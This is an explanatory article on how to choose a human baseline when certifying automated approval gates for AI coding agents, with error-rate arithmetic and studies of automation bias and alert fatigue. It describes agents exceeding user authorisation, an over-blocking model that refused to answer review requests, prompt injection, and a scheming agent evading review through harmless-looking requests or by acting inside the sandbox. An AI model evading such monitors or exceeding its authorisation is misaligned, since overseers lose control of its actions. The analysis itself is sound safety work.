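# Choosing the human baseline for certifying an automated approval gate

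## What an approval gate is and what certifying it involves

An approval gate is an automated check that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect, in place of a person's approval. The action may be releasing a medical test result or running a coding agent's command on a programmer's computer. A coding agent is a program that uses an AI language model to write and run code on request. Certifying a gate requires saying how good it must be, which means choosing something to compare it with.

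The choice of human baseline can decide whether a gate is certified. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2026, describes auto mode, the approval gate in the company's coding agent Claude Code. The gate let through 17% of a set of real dangerous actions. Anthropic wrote that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Auto mode was a substantial improvement for users who had switched off every permission prompt, but arguably a step back for users who read each command carefully before approving it. Many users are in neither group, because they get the prompts but approve them without reading carefully.

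### How a gate works

A coding agent proposes actions one at a time, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists "Approval Gate" among the standard designs for controlling such an agent. Deny rules first block some actions unconditionally, allow rules then pass the low-risk ones, and a human decides the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Auto mode works in roughly the same way, but a second AI model replaces the human. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls auto mode the first deployed permission system for coding agents.

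Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, gives the order of steps as of late November 2026. The user's own rules apply first. They can list commands that always run, commands that always need a prompt and commands that never run, and a matching rule usually decides what happens to a command. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits any command beginning with "python", because a Python script can do nearly anything and the rule would let it run without being examined by the gate. Next, actions that only read and most edits to files inside the project go ahead without further checking. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can review them afterwards in version control, the running record of changes to the code.

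Most other actions go to the classifier, a separate model that only decides whether to block. These actions include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides, and its second decision is final.

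The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes the results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted to hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The drawback is that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

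One of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its internal incident log, shows the kind of action the gate is meant to stop. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only their local copies.

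When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the person goes back to approving by hand. Auto mode resumes when they approve the action in question. In March, Anthropic ended a run at this threshold if there was no person to fall back on. Under the November rules, it withholds the blocked action and lets the agent continue. The default classifier model has also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, so the 17% describes a gate that most users no longer run.

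OpenAI built its gate, Auto-review, around a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. Inside the sandbox, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can read files, edit them in a designated folder and run local commands without approval. It must request approval to do anything else, such as reach the network. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of to the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox's limits stay the same.

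The reviewing agent gets more material than auto mode's classifier does. It receives a condensed transcript that typically includes tool results, and it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact, then returns a decision with a rationale. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer path or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. A user can override a denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The retry also goes through review.

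In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot of auto-review in use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by the Codex agent, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

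### Counting the errors

The seven denials in the snapshot are about 1% of the reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions. A certifier can't tell from either figure how many of the 713 approved actions should have been blocked, or whether the seven denied ones were dangerous. To score the gate, someone has to establish the right decision for each action independently of what the gate did.

That right decision is the reference answer, the label that counts as correct when a certifier scores the gate. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, which tests the gates in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They gave each main task a fixed set of things the agent was permitted to change. Allowing an action was correct if everything it named belonged to that set, and blocking it was correct otherwise. They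 counted a missing verdict as a block because the products behave that way.

Once every action has a reference answer, three measures follow. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the gate allows; much of the literature calls it the false-negative rate. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe actions that the gate blocks. The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous, and it is a property of the traffic, whatever the gate does. With invented counts for 10,000 requests:

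| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-block rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is 100 out of 10,000, also 1%.

One error rate doesn't prove much by itself. A gate can miss no dangerous requests by blocking everything, or block no safe ones by allowing everything. A gate that blocks 30% of requests at random will miss about 70% of the dangerous ones and block about 30% of the safe ones. The two error rates of a random gate add up to about 100%, whatever share it blocks. A minimal test, the no-skill check, is therefore whether the gate blocks dangerous requests at a higher rate than safe ones. The gate in the table passes easily, since it blocks 80% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the safe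 ones.

A certifier who looks only at the miss rate can mistake a gate that blocks too much for a better one. Yang and colleagues ran into such a case when they sent recorded requests from Claude Code's gate to Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model than the usual one. Misses fell from 10 of 24 dangerous actions to 1. But the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 safe actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

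Usually the trade between the errors is deliberate. Auto mode's fast filter, used alone, missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary traffic. With a slower second look added, Anthropic measured 17% missed and 0.4% blocked. Which version is better depends partly on the base rate of dangerous requests. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. Over 10,000 requests, adding the second look lets through about 10 more dangerous actions and blocks about 800 fewer safe ones, or 77 fewer for each extra miss. If only 0.1% are dangerous, it lets through about one more and blocks about 810 fewer, a ratio ten times more favourable at the same error rates.

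The base rate also changes how likely a blocked request is to be dangerous. In the table, 80 of the 179 blocked requests were dangerous, a little under half. With 10 dangerous requests among the 10,000 and the same two error rates, the gate would block 8 of them and about 100 safe ones, so more than nine blocks in ten would be mistaken.

This arithmetic doesn't account for how much harm an error does. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent reconsiders and finds another path. Anthropic points out that false blocks would be far more disruptive if each one ended the session. The harm from a miss may range from nothing noticeable to the loss of a production database.

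### What a certifier commits to

Certifying a gate means stating a claim about it, naming the comparison that supports the claim, deciding in advance what result counts as a pass, and making a person or body accountable for the decision. A good test score is only part of what certification requires.

The claim can be tested only if it states which version of the gate, which kinds of request and which dangers it covers. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it exceeds what the user authorised while trying to help, it makes an honest mistake about what an action will affect, a prompt injection has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The company tuned auto mode to the first two. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review for protection from an agent that strategically hides its intent, since such an agent could make a harmless-looking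 request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. A test of honest mistakes would not show whether either gate can resist a scheming agent.

The pass rule turns the comparison into a decision. For the gate in the table, it might require a miss rate of at most 25% and a false-block rate of at most 2% on test cases chosen beforehand. Fixing the rule before the test prevents people from choosing a baseline to suit the decision they want. Someone who already had the 17% figure could compare it with having no prompts at all to justify releasing the gate, or with the careful user to justify stopping the release, and would be reporting the result accurately in either case.

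Published evaluations so far contain some of these parts. In August 2026, when auto mode became the default on several subscription plans, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared it with a human baseline, claiming that it is "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". The company tested this in several ways, partly through outside firms, and reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but it gave no threshold fixed beforehand. It still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which narrows the claim considerably. OpenAI evaluated Auto-review before using it internally, and Trębacz and colleagues report, among other results, that it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. They write that the results gave them enough confidence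 to deploy, but name no score that would have stopped them. In both cases the gate's developer also decided whether to release it.

The lowest baseline for comparing a gate is no check, where actions run without anyone's approval, as when a Claude Code user bypasses permissions or a Codex user selects Full Access.

A human baseline is the level of human performance, measured or specified, that a certifier compares the gate with. It can describe either a typical approver or an attentive expert. The typical approver, such as Anthropic's "average user", is the person who approves requests today, paying as much attention as people actually do. The attentive expert is a qualified person who examines every request with enough time and information to judge it.

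A fixed floor is a minimum performance set as a number, such as the 25% and 2% above. The gate has to meet it regardless of how well people do the same job.

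## Describing the human check that is to be replaced

Before comparing a gate with the people it would replace, a certifier has to find out what those people do now. Logs and settings files show which requests reached a person and how that person answered. Surveys show how people think they handle the requests. Neither source shows directly whether anyone read a request before approving it, so the certifier has to infer that from several kinds of evidence.

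### Which actions reach a person

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent starts with read-only permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, it asks before it edits files, runs tests or executes commands. The user can approve the action once or allow actions of that kind from then on, which stops further requests for them.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand, as Anthropic reported in August. Of the users counted, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. Anthropic doesn't state whether these two percentages refer to all active users, in which case about 48% allowed nearly any command, or only to those with a rule, in which case about 24% did. The share of users with a hand-made rule was growing by roughly five percentage points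 every five weeks, so a description of the human check can go out of date within months.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off the prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. More experienced users skip manual approval more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on usage logs from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions.

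A certifier without access to a vendor's logs has less evidence. The security company UpGuard (2026) analysed more than 18,000 Claude settings files from public code repositories and reported that one in five developers let agents take high-risk actions without human oversight. But developers don't usually publish these files, as UpGuard acknowledges, and those who do may be less careful than most.

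Settings can also mislead a certifier about who approves an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that the Claude chatbot, with a permission set to "Needs approval", sometimes used an automatic reviewer without notifying the user, and in one case created an email draft that way. A certifier who treated every such setting as a human check would overcount the human checks.

People also supervise agents without approval prompts, by watching and stepping in. New Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people who stop approving each step keep monitoring the work, though it notes that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks. Interrupting is a weaker protection than approval in one respect, because the agent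 has already started acting and could finish a quick deletion before anyone can stop it.

### Reading an approval rate

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many people approve prompts reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

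That concession greatly weakens the inference. If 99% of requests are safe, a perfect approver would approve 99% of them, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Auto-review, an automatic gate, also approved 99% of the requests in OpenAI's snapshot (713 of 720), but that rate doesn't show that the reviewing agent skipped them.

The same approval rate can come from very different approvers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous and that two people each reject 300 prompts:

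| | Dangerous requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | Approval rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 100 | 200 | 97% | 0% |
| Rejects at random | 3 | 297 | 97% | 97% |

An approval rate proves that people missed something only if there were more dangerous prompts than rejections. If 500 of the 10,000 prompts were dangerous, 300 rejections would leave at least 200 misses, a miss rate of at least 40%. That many dangerous prompts seems unlikely in ordinary coding. When Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure may understate the share of prompts that are dangerous, because reversible actions can still do harm and many harmless actions never trigger a prompt.

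The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Rejections fell by more than half, which could mean that people paid less attention, the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or different people were using the product. A rejection also doesn't always mean that someone spotted a danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

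Anthropic supports its reading by noting that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This shows that the same people are willing to refuse, but it is weaker evidence of how closely they read the prompts, because a plan gives them far more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, and few people have such preferences about a command that lists files.

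Decision time, the time between a prompt appearing and the person answering it, is better evidence of whether they read it, but mainly when it is short. Someone who approves a ten-line script in half a second can't have read it. A slow answer proves little, since the person may have been away from the desk. Anthropic's approval figures don't include decision times.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, encountered the problem of slow answers in a related check, human review of code changes that AI agents submit to open-source projects. They compared earlier and later reviews by the same 400 people, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of the reviewers' reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues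 therefore think that the changes waited longer in a queue and then got less attention, not that reviewers spent the extra time reading. They didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule out that the agents' code improved and justified the extra approvals.

A planted test avoids most of this guesswork. The evaluator places a request known to be dangerous among ordinary ones and records whether the reviewer blocks it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, and most of them approved the dangerous command.

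### What developers report

People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without close review. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one of these types without close review. Among the other developers it was 65 of 97 (67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A certifier therefore can't treat a team's thorough code review as evidence that the team reads permission prompts.

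The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others did for six of the seven types of action. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence people gave their agents, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Observing many people is therefore probably a better way to describe a human check than observing a few people on many kinds of task. The records needed for this may be missing, since only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

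For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. One person may do all three on the same day. Most respondents (76.6%) check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 30.8% are more careful at work than on personal projects. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and felt that reviewing each request defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

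Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadlines, and that a permission system shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. The same caution applies to using past approvals as reference answers for certification, because users may have approved actions they didn't want.

These self-reports probably make the human check look better than it is. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, so their figures don't distinguish developers who skim every prompt from those whose rules leave only a few to skim. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they count it as a habit rather than a mistake.

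Stated preferences can also differ from behaviour. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background set standing rules for a simulated agent. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", yet people had themselves approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the user's request and still ran.

### What the approver sees

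Even an attentive person can't catch a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them. User review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, a setting developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

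The command "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Long commands are hard to judge because even a simple change can be difficult to pick out. To replace one word in one file, Codex showed the user a dense line of shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The same prompt included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future.

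The 290 reports don't provide a failure rate, because people post about a wiped drive but rarely about an approval that went well, and Zhong and colleagues had no count of the prompts behind the reports. Their analysis does give a reason to record the prompt itself. If a gate receives the conversation and the person sees only a command, the gate may do better because it has more information, and a clearer prompt might narrow the difference.

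### Writing the account

For each kind of action that the gate will judge, the certifier should record whether a person, a standing rule, an automatic reviewer or nobody decides today. Where a person decides, the certifier should also record what that person sees, how long they take and what evidence there is that they read it. The description should give the share of actions, rather than of sessions or users, that nobody checks. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts, and each contains three times as many actions as other sessions, then half of all actions run without a prompt.

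A single average would hide how much the gate's effect varies between users. In an invented example where 1% of each group's actions are dangerous, people who barely read the prompts miss 80% of the dangerous actions, careful readers miss 10%, and the gate misses 20%.

| How users handle actions today | Actions | Dangerous actions | Misses today | Misses with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 7,000 | 70 | 70 | 14 |
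| Approve with little reading | 2,000 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Read carefully | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 87 | 20 |

The gate reduces missed dangerous actions from 87 to 20 overall, mostly among users who had no check. It also misses a smaller share than the typical approver, since the two groups who get prompts miss 17 of 30 dangerous actions (57%) between them. However, it doubles the misses among careful readers.

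Real groups are unlikely to face the same dangers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. If people switch off prompts mainly in such environments, the 70 misses in the top row would do less damage than the same number on a production system. The account should therefore also record where each group's agents run.

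## Why people miss rare dangers in a stream of approvals

A person can have everything needed to recognise a dangerous request and still approve it. Psychologists have studied such lapses in pilots, radiologists, baggage screeners and prescribing doctors, and have traced them to several causes. A certifier needs to tell these causes apart because they depend on different things. The same person's miss rate may change with the advice they get, the other work they are doing, the number of warnings they have already answered, and how rarely a danger turns up.

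### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with what an automated system proposes, or to miss what it does not flag. Following a wrong proposal is called an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because no alert appeared is called an error of omission.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the map and gauges were always right.

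The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves, missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the aid helped, and would not notice how much worse it made people at catching its failures.

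Professional experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
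|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make, and that the readings had no real consequences. Other studies give lower figures. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In another, cited in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong computer advice in 6% of cases.

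Errors of omission can be just as large among specialists. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median miss rate rose from 29% without AI to 61% with it.

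False alarms from the AI did no such harm. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The AI gave each flagged region a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy image on which the AI marked three regions, none scoring above 35%. Six of the ten readers flagged that image on their own, but only two did with the AI.

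Wrong advice from language models also misleads doctors, even those trained to use the models critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on such use. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because only half of the recommendations they were offered contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average suggests. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

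A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could check this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* because their AI produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them in only some. When its suggestion was wrong, the 13 doctors' leading diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and one author is affiliated with the AI's maker. Still, because doctors often matched wrong suggestions they had not seen, a certifier who counted every match as deference could badly overestimate automation bias.

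Some of this deference would occur with human advisers too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Deferring is also often sensible. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with an AI in 499 readings of ear images. They deferred to it in 395 of them, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they did not defer, they were right 32% of the time. Training people to distrust a system this accurate could easily increase their errors.

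### Complacency when other tasks compete

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. A developer who approves commands while answering messages and supervising two other agents meets one of these conditions, and probably two.

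Complacency overlaps with automation bias, which *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says is more likely under heavy workload and time pressure. But people also follow wrong advice when they have time to think, as the doctors in Pakistan did with 75 minutes for six cases. Skitka's students had to steer continuously while they watched the gauges. Her experiment had no version with less to do, so we can't tell how many of their misses came from the competing task.

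If complacency explains most of the misses, an approver should do much better in a quiet test room than at work. The approver may also catch a smaller share of an agent's remaining mistakes as the agent becomes more reliable. The human baseline would then fall even though the approver had the same skills and read the same prompts.

### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. It is a common explanation for how doctors treat drug-safety alerts. Prescribing software shows these alerts when, for instance, two drugs may interact badly, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

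*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in American primary care practices between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts and overrode the rest. The researchers examined a sample of 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

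The share of real dangers that people ignored may therefore differ from the 60% override rate, but it could still be high. If the sample were typical of all overrides, prescribers would have wrongly overridden about 4,750 alerts. They would then have missed about a third of the alerts that deserved action, even if all of the roughly 9,940 alerts they accepted were justified. However, the sample came from the most frequent overriders, so the true share could be different.

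These figures fit habituation but don't prove it, because a prescriber might have overridden 60% of alerts from the first day. To prove it, a study would have to follow the same people over time, as Yu and colleagues did with code reviewers, and rule out other reasons for any change. If people do habituate, a baseline taken from someone's first twenty prompts will overstate how well the same person performs a year later.

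### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first examined it by having participants search images for a target and varying how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

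Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions. Training doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and up to 95% for baggage screeners at work. Rarity is unlikely to be the only reason for these misses, since real tumours and weapons can also be hard to see.

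There are at least two explanations, and the first is haste. People who almost always answer "nothing there" get quicker at giving that answer, and sometimes give it before they have noticed the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances. The second is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. When Wolfe and colleagues made people answer more slowly, detection of rare targets didn't improve, which counts against haste as the whole explanation. This result also gives little reason to expect that a compulsory delay before the "approve" button becomes active would help much.

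A classifier that judges each request separately, as most gates do, has the same miss rate for a given kind of danger whether that danger makes up 1% of requests or half of them. People miss a larger share of dangers when they are rare, so a human baseline is incomplete unless the certifier states how common the danger was in the test.

Filtering out safe requests raises the base rate of dangerous ones among those that remain, but often not by enough to keep reviewers from missing them. In an article in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe calculated that if about 0.4% of women screened have breast cancer, removing the safest half of the images would raise the share only to 0.8%. A sandbox can filter much more strongly. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. If ten of the 10,000 had been dangerous and all ten had reached review, the base rate would have risen from 0.1% to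 1.4%, which is still close to the level at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets.

### What reduces the errors

Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Only teaching students about errors of commission and omission beforehand reduced how often they followed wrong instructions. They still followed an average of 2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Ordering students to verify every instruction made no reliable difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, but that person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment only tested the effect of a busy partner. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission.

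It is unclear whether the course helped the doctors in Pakistan because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it. The trial can show only that the training didn't prevent the errors. Learning from experience may not be much better. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) let physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had misclassified and see the results. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

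Accountability seems to make people more careful only when they feel it. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a study in an airline-style flight simulator in which making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may simply have been more careful people to begin with. Still, the finding suggests that a policy stating who is responsible for approvals will achieve little by itself.

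Better displays have had more success, depending on what they add. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models supplied the ratings, so the doctors were partly relying on a second automated check, and the gain doesn't necessarily mean they read more carefully.

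Showing people the system's reasoning is a more familiar idea, but it helped less in the one test of it here. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a model's misleading answer did no better after reading the reasoning behind it.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms. An organisation could copy this by occasionally sending its approvers batches of known dangerous requests, but it should expect them to block more safe ones afterwards. Planting single known targets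 among ordinary cases is less promising, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each case.

Showing fewer prompts should reduce habituation and give people more time for each one, but it may help less than expected. In the prescribing study, the practices had already screened their alerts to keep out clinically unimportant ones, and prescribers still overrode 60% of the rest.

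### From taking advice to approving an action

Most of these experiments differ from an approval prompt in ways that could push the miss rate up or down. A radiologist can form an opinion from the image and compare it with the AI's. Someone approving an agent's command has usually not worked out which command they would have run, so they have nothing to compare it with, which could make them more likely to approve it. But the approver also has an easier question, because they only need to decide whether the action is acceptable. A command that deletes a whole disk may also stand out far more than a faint tumour.

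An agent that asks for permission hasn't said that the action is safe, but its explanation of why the action is needed can work much like advice. A person following the session can usually read that explanation, while auto mode's classifier can't.

The experiments on advice also included errors far more often than an agent's ordinary requests are likely to. Suggestions were wrong for 12 images in 40, or 3 cases in 6, which gave people many chances to become suspicious. If only one request in several hundred were dangerous, people would have fewer such chances and the low-prevalence effect would be stronger, so the experiments could understate how often people would miss dangerous requests. However, the flaws in the advice were often subtle, which could make the experiments overstate the misses.

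Motives also differ. A baggage screener gains nothing when a bag goes through, whereas a developer wants the agent to finish and loses time by refusing. The developer's own files may also be at risk, which is a reason to take more care than a student in a simulator would. Studies of mammograms or simulated gauges can't show how these differences balance out, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments with permission prompts.

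### One person, several baselines

Expertise helps people reach a better answer once they look closely, but it doesn't ensure that they look closely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the share of harmless scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, also reports that experts follow wrong advice less often. But the screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience and still overlooked more cancers when the AI gave no alert. A certifier who gives specialists the ordinary queue at its ordinary speed is therefore measuring well-trained typical approvers,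 not attentive experts.

Typical approvers are just as easy to mismeasure, because a convenient test removes the conditions that cause people to miss things.

| Cause of misses | A test that would make people look better than they are at work |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Testers see the bare command, without the agent's explanation or another tool's verdict |
| Complacency | Testers have nothing to do except answer prompts |
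| Habituation | Testers answer ten prompts of a kind they have never seen before |
| Low-prevalence effect | Half of the requests are dangerous |

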